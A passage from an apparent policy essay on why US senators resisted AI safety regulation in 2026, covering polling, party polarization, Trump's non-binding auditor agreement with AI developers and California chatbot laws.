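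One objection is therefore weak evidence of how many senators would have voted for the bill. Kennedy himself gave better evidence when he said there was "no appetite" for regulation among his Republican colleagues, although 79 percent of Republicans in the Maryland survey wanted a federal agency. John Thune, the Republican leader, said there was no urgency and blamed Democrats for holding up a different AI bill, which a Senate committee had passed in 2024.

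The people polled, however, said they wanted a new agency with enforcement powers, whereas Kennedy's bill offered a switch that companies would control themselves. The closest evidence on the switch comes from the Engagious focus groups, which liked the idea but were small.

Part of the gap probably exists because few voters name AI among their most important issues. A senator risks little by ignoring an opinion that most voters hold weakly, and Paul could object without expecting many people in Kentucky to base their vote on it.

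Party loyalty may divide voters over the danger from AI. In *How new issues become polarized*, Schiff notes that early AI policymaking in the United States looked bipartisan and asks whether it will stay that way. His study draws on a survey of 129 state legislators, fewer than 2 percent of the total, and on debates over laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. In Washington, by September 2026, Trump was accusing Democrats of promoting fears about AI, and Thune was accusing them of politicising the issue. Republican and Democratic voters in the Maryland survey were only 6 points apart on the agency. If Republican voters come to associate the danger with Democrats, that gap could widen, however campaigners describe AI.

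At the end of September, about two weeks after calling the fears a hoax, Trump approved an agreement with AI developers that provides for independent auditors and regular meetings to work out good practice. Vedomosti points out that the agreement isn't legally binding. Trump rejects the whole idea of a takeover but can apparently still accept auditors, whose work doesn't require a theory of what a machine wants.

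In California, Governor Newsom signed some binding laws that Greenhut dislikes, part of a group of measures to protect children and require chatbots to make certain disclosures. These measures address the nearer harms that Trippenbach and colleagues tell campaigners to start with. It isn't clear that wider safety rules will follow.
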